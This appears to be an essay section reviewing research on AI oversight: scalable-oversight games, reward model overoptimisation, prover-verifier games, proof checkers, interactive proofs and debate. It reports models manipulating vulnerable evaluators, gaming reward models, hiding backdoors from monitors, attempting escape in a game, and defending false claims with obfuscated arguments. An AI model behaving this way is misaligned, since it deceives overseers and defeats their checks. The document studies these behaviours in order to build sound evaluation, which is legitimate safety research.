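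Another early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, comes closer to an optimizer that adapts to particular evaluators. It trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Filtering out problematic outputs with AI judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The models learned to distinguish between evaluators through training alone, as premise 2 requires, but only within the kinds of situations they had trained on.

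### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, took a different approach and had models compete directly. In each of four games, one model acts as the overseer, called the Guard, and another as an opponent, called Houdini, that tries to defeat it. The models play both roles against one another, and each gets a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning. An overseer rated E_G defeats an opponent rated E_H with probability

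1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points leaves it with 1 chance in 11, or about 9%.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models defend opposite answers and the overseer picks one. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a flaw in a program and the overseer inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

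The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. Skill at tic-tac-toe levels off early, because two perfect players always draw. A simple counting game showed all three stages. If the overseer's skill levels off before its opponent's, making the overseer more capable no longer helps.

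The slopes of the rising parts differed between games. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with general ability while opponents hardly did. In Mafia, both improved, but overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved more than overseers because more capable models were better at producing a flaw that worked. They were no more likely to get a working flaw past the overseer.

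A small calculation shows why these slopes matter. Suppose the opponent always leads the overseer by 400 points of general ability, and that the two roles would be equally skilled at a general rating of 1,000. In the first case, each point of general ability adds 1 point to the overseer's skill and 0.5 to the opponent's. In the second, it adds 1 to both, and in the third, 0.5 to the overseer's and 1 to the opponent's. The overseer's chances of winning are then:

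| Overseer's general rating | Overseer gains faster | Equal gains | Opponent gains faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,400 | 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 1,800 | 76% | 9% | 1% |

The gap in general ability is the same throughout the table, but the overseer eventually gains the advantage in one case and has almost no chance in another. The capability gap alone therefore does not determine whether oversight works. The outcome also depends on whether the task rewards skill at checking more than skill at deceiving, and on how long each skill keeps improving.

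### Overseeing in stages

If the gap is too large for one step, developers might cross it in several. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step.

Suppose both roles gain skill equally fast, at one point per point of general ability, and the opponent is again 400 points ahead. If the task favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points each, the overseer has a net advantage of 200 points at each step and wins each with probability 0.76, so both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps give 56%, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the smaller gap at each step. If the task favours neither side, a single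 step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Extra steps therefore help only when the task already gives the overseer a large enough advantage.

For their own games, the researchers estimated the success of nested oversight across a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
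| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time. If the figures for the other games are accurate, they are low enough to rule out relying on this kind of oversight alone. But they are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest observable gap was 274 points, and the strongest model was an early-2025 version of GPT-4o. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. In practice, an overseer that wrongly trusts one model may pass its errors on to every later stage.

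The opponents in these games could reason about their overseer, unlike the blindly trained models in most of the other experiments. But they did so because the researchers told them to, and they were not trained against any particular overseer. The games therefore test how well 2025 models could plan a deception on request, not how often a model would choose to deceive or how well it would do after thousands of attempts against the same overseer.

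### Retraining the evaluator

Another way to improve an evaluator is to retrain it on the optimizer's latest outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and compared pairs of answers from the current language model. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons, then used the smaller model's scores to train the language model.

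The small reward model's scores came closer to the large one's with each round. In the first round, long training drove the language model's true score, as measured by the large reward model, below zero. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive even under long training, at least when the language model started afresh in each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some gaming remained after the fourth in every variant the researchers tried. This suggests that repeated correction can keep errors bounded, even if it does not remove them.

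The most reliable variant kept all the old comparisons and reset the language model to its original state before each round. When the model continued from where it had stopped, it gamed the reward model again in the second round, even though the reward model had improved, and its average true score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's outputs having become less varied, which gave later training little to learn from. Resetting the model also erases whatever it has learned about its evaluator, so the most reliable variant does not test an optimizer that remembers how earlier versions of the evaluator failed.

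*Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model while the optimizer is training. When a model was trained on maths problems against a fixed reward model, its accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, just as its reward jumped to almost the maximum. With continual updates, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%. Training with simple rules for checking answers also produced steady progress, so this task had a reliable check. It remains unclear how well the method would work on tasks without one.

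Where no such check exists, another model can look for gaming, as the Qwen Team's reviewing agent does. The method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) similarly uses a language model to write penalties for new tricks, and drops penalties that the optimizer no longer triggers. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robots, explains that training moves a system towards cases where its evaluator is wrong, so a one-time correction stops working after the next round. The search for new tricks therefore has to continue. An optimizer could also model the language model that writes the penalties and look for tricks it would miss, but none of these experiments tested this.

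### Training provers and verifiers in turn

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker to make the evaluator stronger. A large model, the *prover*, solves school maths problems and tries to convince a smaller model, the *verifier*, that its solutions are correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing solutions that are correct when it plays a helpful role, and for convincing solutions that are wrong when it plays a sneaky one. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on the earlier provers' solutions, which they label as right or wrong using the known answers.

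The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers tested them by training new provers purely to attack them, using three reward schemes. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps from the second round onwards. When it had a thousandth, two attacks kept succeeding until the later rounds. An evaluator much weaker than its opponent could therefore learn to resist it, at least within that training budget. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that better evaluators only change which tricks work, but the researchers acknowledge that these attacks were far from a complete test.

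People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as the training rounds went on. They judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately, as its mistakes had become subtler, though the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, although they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a model's close copy may be a worse judge of its work than a weaker but different model. The prover would also be exploiting its ability to predict the verifier, which would be an example of premise 2. Every prover began each round from the same starting point, as in the most reliable variant of iterated retraining, so none could build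 on experience with earlier verifiers.

But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check. Developers would then have less reason to give up checkable solutions for the sake of accuracy.

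The original method also depends on knowing the right answer to every training problem. School maths has answer keys, but on harder tasks the labels might have to come from the best available evaluator. A wrong solution that fooled this evaluator would be labelled correct. The helpful prover would earn reward for producing it, and the verifier would learn to accept it.

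## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Kirchner and colleagues could train their verifiers because school maths comes with answer keys. On harder problems nobody has a key, but an evaluator may not need one if it can check an answer it could never have found. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve because you have to try many candidates, though checking a finished grid is trivial. Similarly, a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but checking that the site works is quick. If most tasks are like this, a weak evaluator might keep pace with a much stronger optimizer.

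People who hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one often conflate three claims. The first is that checking takes less work than producing. The second is that the evaluator has the time and skill to check. The third is that checking is *robust*, meaning that it gives the right verdict even on outputs designed to pass.

If a thousand engineers need a year to design a computer chip and a hundred need a year to check it, checking takes a tenth of the labor, but a customer with five engineers still can't do it. Trying out a website takes less work than building one, and the customer can do it, but the test isn't robust, because a site that appears to work perfectly may be sending its users' passwords to a thief. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it, feasible for the customer, and robust, since any grid that obeys the rules is a solution, no matter who filled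 it in or why.

The pessimistic argument can hold even if checking an answer takes less work than producing one and evaluators have the resources to do it. To rebut the argument, the checking must also be robust. The visible tests in SpecBench were easy to run, but a lookup table passed 97% of them.

### Problems with short certificates

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the sudoku example exact. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a *certificate*, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90. The certificate is 89, which a single division confirms. Finding 89 takes more work, and the gap widens for longer numbers. *Asymmetric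 generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible even though checking an answer takes a split second. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

Checking whether one number is a factor of another is robust because the check tests exactly the property people care about. Since 88 does not divide 8,633, no optimizer can make it pass the check.

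Problems in NP are guaranteed to have a short, easily checked proof only when the answer is "yes". For example, a single input that crashes a program proves that the program can crash. If no such input exists, someone has to rule out every possible input, and there may be no short proof that they have. Many safety questions also require ruling something out, such as whether a plan is free of hidden messages. Even when the plan contains none, reading it may not be enough to show that.

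### Wentworth's counterexample

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people draw too much comfort from P ≠ NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he takes the conjecture to mean only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation."

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts, so no algorithm can check every answer to this task.

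The producer picks one program that it understands, while the checker has to judge whatever program it receives. A commenter on the post gave an example that avoids impossible computations. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but a person who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the primes, the checker doesn't have to factor anything. Similarly, no algorithm can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, but checking a written proof that it does is routine. The counterexample is therefore much weaker if the checker can demand a certificate of this kind along with the answer.

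Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program's behaviour with checking statements that somebody has proposed. They proved that the two problems are equivalent when there are only finitely many possible statements, since anyone with a working checker could try each one in turn. But this equivalence ignores running time, and trying every statement might take longer than the age of the universe. In practice, then, checking can still be much faster than finding.

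### Sending back what the checker cannot follow

A checker also doesn't have to reach a verdict on every program. If someone asks for a program that halts and receives one whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics, they can reject it and ask for a simpler one. The programming newsletter Computer Things similarly says of Rice's theorem that a check that is impossible for programs in general may be possible in a specific domain, though it can take a lot of effort.

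Websites already work like this. It is hard to confirm that an arbitrary piece of HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so most sites don't let visitors submit any. They accept a much simpler formatting language that can't express the dangerous parts of HTML.

Rejecting what you don't understand works only if you can tell that you don't understand it, and a flawed argument can seem clear. Alfred Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anyone when he published a flawed proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, but mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the error. An optimizer that searches for outputs people will approve is more likely than an honest mathematician to produce flawed arguments that seem clear.

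One of Wentworth's critics therefore proposed a different use of checking, in which AI systems look for security flaws in programs and people check only the reports. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a flaw, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. The critic had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Once someone had pointed out the trick, even laypeople could recognize it fairly quickly.

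The reply was that these examples are weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that they could not recognize even after an explanation. But difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone who fails to convince others by explaining a flaw can also demonstrate it by carrying out the attack. These answers are convincing for software, where people can settle the dispute by running the program, but they help less with a policy proposal or a theory of alignment.

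Another commenter raised a harder problem. If developers fix each flaw an AI points out until it reports no more, they still have to decide whether the program is clean or the AI has missed or concealed something. More critics help only if they miss different things, as Mahran's combined judges did. Three critics that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but at least 5% if they share a blind spot that covers 5% of flaws. Debate, which rewards a second AI for exposing the first one's errors, is meant to make it more informative when a critic reports no flaws.

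### What Christiano claims

Christiano is the best-known defender of the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Yudkowsky appears to think that people could not check an AI's contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this view "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" because it conflicts with experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain."

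The claim that checking is easier than producing is about the relative effort of the two tasks. Christiano adds that it is not part of his central hopes for alignment. In the same post, he agrees with Yudkowsky that we probably can't build a reward function that we would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible. The two positions are compatible because most experience with evaluating research comes from judging people who were trying to do good work, which provides little evidence about outputs that an optimizer has selected for their effect on the judge.

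Wentworth attributes a stronger view to Christiano in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His "best guess" is that Christiano considers checking generally easy, which would make it possible to delegate almost anything, including alignment research. Several readers objected that this misrepresents Christiano, because checking can be easier than producing without being easy. For example, a buyer may miss some of a refrigerator's faults but still find faults more easily than they could build a better refrigerator. One reader added that Christiano doesn't think delegation works in general, and gave hiring as a case where Christiano finds it hard to verify that someone is good at the job. Christiano's published sentence supports the readers, since it only compares the difficulty of checking with that of producing.

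There is still disagreement about which properties people can check. Wentworth says that if he picks a household object at random and researches it thoroughly, he usually finds faults that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. This resembles premise 4, with sales in place of reward. In one reader's experience, though, learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever ideas behind them.

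A harder case is choosing the refrigerator that best serves Wentworth's long-term values, because he could not write down a test for it. He could not even check a supposed proof that a particular refrigerator was best, since he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. Another commenter replied that this has little to do with complexity theory. Complexity theory is about how long it takes to solve exactly stated problems, and nobody has stated the refrigerator problem exactly.

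Wentworth thinks one important property that is hard to check is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it, even if most others are easy to check. He suggests strategic deception as a candidate. His conclusion fits a standard under which evaluators must never be fooled. If errors only have to stay bounded, it also matters how often systems have the dangerous property and how much evidence partial checks provide.

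*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* likewise distinguishes between kinds of alignment research and is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. Experiments can still mislead, as when models learned to game benchmarks. Formal methods offer a much stronger check, at least for claims that people can state exactly.

### A fixed evaluator that the optimizer knows completely

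A formal proof is a proof written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Lean is a widely used language of this kind. Its *kernel*, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results.

If the axioms are true, the rules lead only from truths to truths, and the kernel applies them correctly, then an optimizer cannot prove a false statement, because no such proof exists. This holds even though the kernel never changes, its code is public, and an optimizer can run it privately as often as it likes. According to the pessimistic argument, those features should make the kernel easy to game.

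A toy checker works the same way. Suppose it accepts only lists of numbers that start at 0 and rise by 2 at each step. Studying its code will never help anyone produce an accepted list that ends in 7, because every number in an accepted list is even. If the evaluator in the earlier example were a sound proof checker, it would wrongly approve none of the million possible outputs, so even a complete search would find nothing to exploit. Knowing how the kernel works helps the optimizer only to produce valid proofs, since it can test its drafts and correct the steps that fail.

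A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person 197 days to read at one line per second without a break. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

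A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At one line per second, the shorter version takes about 21 hours to read. The length doesn't affect the kernel's check, but it matters to people who want to understand why the hypothesis is true.

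A proof assistant's kernel cannot discover proofs and has no mathematical insight, but it can still check proofs written by a far more capable system, because checking a step requires none of the abilities used to find it.

Mathematicians have also begun to withhold results until a computer has checked them. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster said that he and his collaborators had Lean-verified proofs of three results related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They held back a further result because its verification had not finished, applying to their own work the policy of rejecting what the checker cannot follow.

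### What a formal proof still depends on

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. A bug that let through a contradiction could make anything provable, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A skilled enough optimizer might look for such a bug instead of a proof, and the pessimistic argument would then apply again. But the kernel is small enough for people to study closely, and programmers have written independent checkers for Lean proofs in other languages. An invalid proof would have to exploit an error in each checker to pass them all.

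The kernel also has to receive the right material. A Lean file can introduce new axioms, leave gaps marked as unfinished, or contain code that interferes with the check. A tool called comparator guards against this by checking that a submission proves the statement agreed in advance and uses only permitted axioms. Anthropic reports that the Lean version of an earlier Claude result, a by-product of a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, passed this test. Two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, separately studied the argument to understand what was new in it.

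No proof checker can verify that the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes "every even number greater than 2 and less than 2". No such number exists, so the statement is vacuously true and the checker accepts a one-line proof. An optimizer that writes its own formal statements could exploit such errors while submitting only valid proofs.

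More subtle mismatches come from Lean's conventions. Functions in Lean usually need a value for every input, so Lean's standard mathematical library, Mathlib, sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0. It also gives the zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis is about, an artificial value at 1, where the function is normally undefined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that built this theory in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 keeps the artificial value from affecting the result.

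People can read that statement in a minute. They also have to check the definitions behind it, which takes longer but far less time than reading 17 million lines. The same project used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a well-known result about primes. This is some evidence that the definitions are right, since a serious error would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove.

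It helps that mathematicians agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone tried to prove it with AI. Ordinary software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it should do. Wentworth notes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that describing what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the program, if he understands what he wants well enough to describe it at all. For such tasks, a proof checker moves the risk of gaming from the proof to the specification. That may still be progress, because a specification can be much shorter than the program, and people can write it before the optimizer runs.

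### Catching a false answer with random coins

A proof checker reads every step. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check one kind of answer with much less work than it takes to compute. Suppose someone multiplies two large square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and says that the product is C. The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Freivalds' test does the following instead:

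1. Toss a coin for each of the n columns, and write the results as a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two answers agree.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² steps, so the whole test takes about 3n². For n = 10,000, that is 300 million steps instead of a trillion.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer submits (19, 22) and (43, 51). There are four possible results of the coin tosses:

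| Coins r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The test catches this false product half the time, and it catches every other false product at least as often. To see why, let D = AB − C be the table of errors. If C is wrong, some entry d of D is not zero. With all the other coins fixed, changing the coin for d's column from 0 to 1 changes the number in d's row of D times r by d, so that number can be zero for at most one of the two results. At least half of all possible sequences of coin tosses therefore expose the error.

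A false product passes each test with probability at most 1/2. If the test is repeated 20 times with new coin flips, the probability that a false product passes every time is at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For n = 10,000, the 20 tests take about 6 billion steps, less than 1% of the work of computing the product.

The test still works if the producer knows everything about it except how the coins will land. If the producer knew that they would come up (1, 1), it could submit a first row of (20, 21) instead of the correct (19, 22). Both rows add up to 41, so the test would miss the error. For any matrix with more than 20 columns, a producer that knew all 20 lists in advance could always find an error that all of them miss. The evaluator must therefore toss its coins after receiving the answer.

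The test must also use new random lists each time. A developer who reused the same lists throughout training would turn it into an ordinary fixed evaluator. For large matrices, it would always miss certain errors, and training could find them by trial and error even if the model knew nothing about the lists.

An evaluator that flips fresh coins can still accept a false product. If an optimizer submits a million false products and each one faces 20 tests, about one may get through. But each additional test halves the risk, so one more test per submission offsets a doubling in the number of attempts. With 60 tests per submission, the chance that even one of a billion false products gets through is less than one in a billion. The evaluator can therefore keep pace with an optimizer that makes many more attempts by doing only slightly more work on each one.

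### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test involves a single submission. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff extended the idea to conversations in 1985. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true by answering its questions. The verifier can toss coins but has limited time to compute, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. The protocol has to provide two guarantees:

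- *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier, either always or with high probability.
- *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small stated probability, whatever strategy it uses.

Freivalds' test has perfect completeness, because a correct product always passes. With 20 rounds, its soundness error is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

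In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that the balls have different colours. The colour-blind person holds one ball in each hand, hides them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend has to say whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend is always right. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is again less than one in a million.

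The coin must be private, because a friend who could see the swap in a mirror would answer correctly with identical balls too. Even when the coin is private, the procedure shows only that the friend can tell the balls apart, which they might do by a scratch rather than by colour.

This adds to Mahran's account of evaluators that cannot tell two things apart. The colour-blind person cannot see the difference between the balls but can still verify that there is one. The two results are consistent because the person knows from the coin tosses which ball is which and can compare this with the friend's answers. But the friend wants to demonstrate the difference. An AI that has replaced a diamond with a picture has no such motive, and the procedure does not force it to reveal the difference.

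Interaction also helps with problems that have no known short certificate. One commenter on Wentworth's comparison with Christiano gave the example of counting the combinations of true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Computer scientists generally believe that a written count is hard to check, but in 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for the count.

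Take the formula "x or y", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values over the four combinations gives the correct count, 3. The verifier could do this directly here, but a formula with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰ combinations. The protocol avoids adding them all up:

1. The prover adds up the expression for y = 0 and y = 1 only, which leaves x + 1. The verifier checks that the values of this at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
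2. A prover who falsely says that the count is 4 has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, whose values 1 and 3 add up to 4.
3. The verifier picks a random whole number for x between 0 and 100. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false expression gives a wrong value with probability at least 100/101.
4. The prover now has to defend that wrong value in the same way, with one variable fewer. Once the verifier has picked a number for every variable, it calculates the original expression itself and compares the results.

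To go undetected, a lying prover has to be lucky in at least one round. With two variables, the chance is at most 2/101, or about 2%, and it becomes negligible if the verifier chooses from a much larger range of numbers. The prover must commit to each answer before it learns the next random number, as in Freivalds' test.

Adi Shamir later proved that every problem in the class *PSPACE* has an interactive proof. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time. They include deciding who can force a win in many board games. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* suggested that checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world might be about as hard as these problems. If so, the difficulty alone would not put the check beyond a limited verifier. The greater obstacle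 is that nobody can state the question exactly.

Completeness may also fail in practice. The theory assumes the honest prover can compute for as long as it needs, but a real AI may be unable to work out the answers that would defend a true claim. The verifier would then reject some true claims, though it would still not accept false ones.

Soundness covers every message the prover could send, even if the prover models the verifier perfectly, but it doesn't cover an AI that breaks into the verifier's computer and reads the coins or changes the verdict. As long as the AI cannot do that, greater intelligence does not improve its odds of getting a false answer accepted. In Freivalds' test, premise 1 is still true because every set of coin tosses misses some false products, but premise 2 fails because the optimizer cannot predict which products will be missed. With a correct proof checker, premise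 1 fails.

The pessimistic argument is therefore false as a claim about all evaluators. It could still hold for tasks without an exact check, such as judging whether a research report's evidence supports its conclusions. On these tasks a person eventually has to judge, and a proof of soundness has to assume something about how reliable that person's judgement is.

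## Debate protocols and the strategies they rule out

*Debate* is a method for training and overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue before a judge who may know far less than either of them. Each earns reward by exposing the other's mistakes, until the dispute narrows to a point the judge can settle. For example, a judge who can't assess a whole research report may still be able to assess one sentence of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and researchers have since designed stricter rules. Under some of these, they can prove that no strategy for defending a false claim succeeds with more than a small probability, even if the debater defending it can predict every answer the judge would give.

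### A game with a weak judge

The original debate game is zero-sum. Two debaters see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person picks the winner based on who said the most that was true and useful.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each statement and still be wrong, so the debate continues until one debater resigns, expecting that nothing more will change the judge's mind.

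The debate follows a single line of argument. The debaters don't list the beaches of Bali or the summer temperatures in Alaska, and if Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough counterargument to Alaska. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, so that well-trained debaters would both tell the truth. Only experiments can settle whether this holds for human judges, but there is a theorem for an idealized judge.

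### Why one path through the tree is enough

In the theorem, the judge is an algorithm instead of a person, and it must run in *polynomial time*, as a certificate check in NP must. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a judge of this kind with which debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes.

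Each turn extends what the judge can settle. Alone, it can settle only the problems it can solve itself. If Alice may give it a certificate, it can also settle problems in NP. If Bob may reply, it can settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply. With more turns, the question becomes whether

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

where q is the question, H is the judge, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses x₀ and x₂, and Bob chooses x₁ and x₃. If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, formulas like this cover all of PSPACE.

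Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, and a small case shows how it works. There are six primes below 16, but Alice says that there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left:

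| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's number | How she splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | – |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is not, and Alice loses. The debate visited only five of the 31 nodes in the full tree of ranges. A debate over numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take only 1,000 rounds. One path is enough because a false total always has at least one false part, and Bob chooses which part to follow. If Alice had given the right total and split it correctly, Bob would have found nothing false to point to.

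Interactive proofs also cover PSPACE, and they need only one prover instead of two debaters. But the interactive proof for counting the true-or-false combinations that satisfy a formula has the verifier calculate the formula at numbers like 57, which stand for neither true nor false. The verifier can do this only because it has the formula, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. Debate theorists therefore represent human judgement as a *human judgement oracle*, a black box that the debaters and judge can ask a simple question to get a person's answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the general theorem about interactive proofs and PSPACE fails once computations may query such an oracle. Competition between two debaters still works. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents a method that needs only one prover and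 an oracle, but it works only under extra conditions.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the example with primes, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. A debater with unlimited computing power can count the primes in each half, but a real one may not be able to. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the same problem had come up in tests with human debaters and judges. Someone defending a wrong answer to a physics problem could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which both debaters knew was flawed though neither could say where.

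Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly show that it is not prime, but his test does not reveal the factors. Alice splits her claim into two, that the number has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. She picks X so that the smallest factor seems equally likely to lie on either side. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't tell which without finding out where a factor lies, and no published method can do that for such numbers in a reasonable time. He has to guess, and Alice splits the range again.

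Bob could instead defend his answer by proving that the test is reliable. Alice can then make the same complaint he made, that the proof must contain an error somewhere, though she can't tell where. Each side has a long argument, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick, because a search for factors looks very different from an ordinary proof. They found no such warning sign in the physics arguments. They also give a general method for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise, the first is. They show how to repeat this so that exactly one of the final claims is false. After ten rounds, Bob's chance of picking the false claim is 1 in 1,024.

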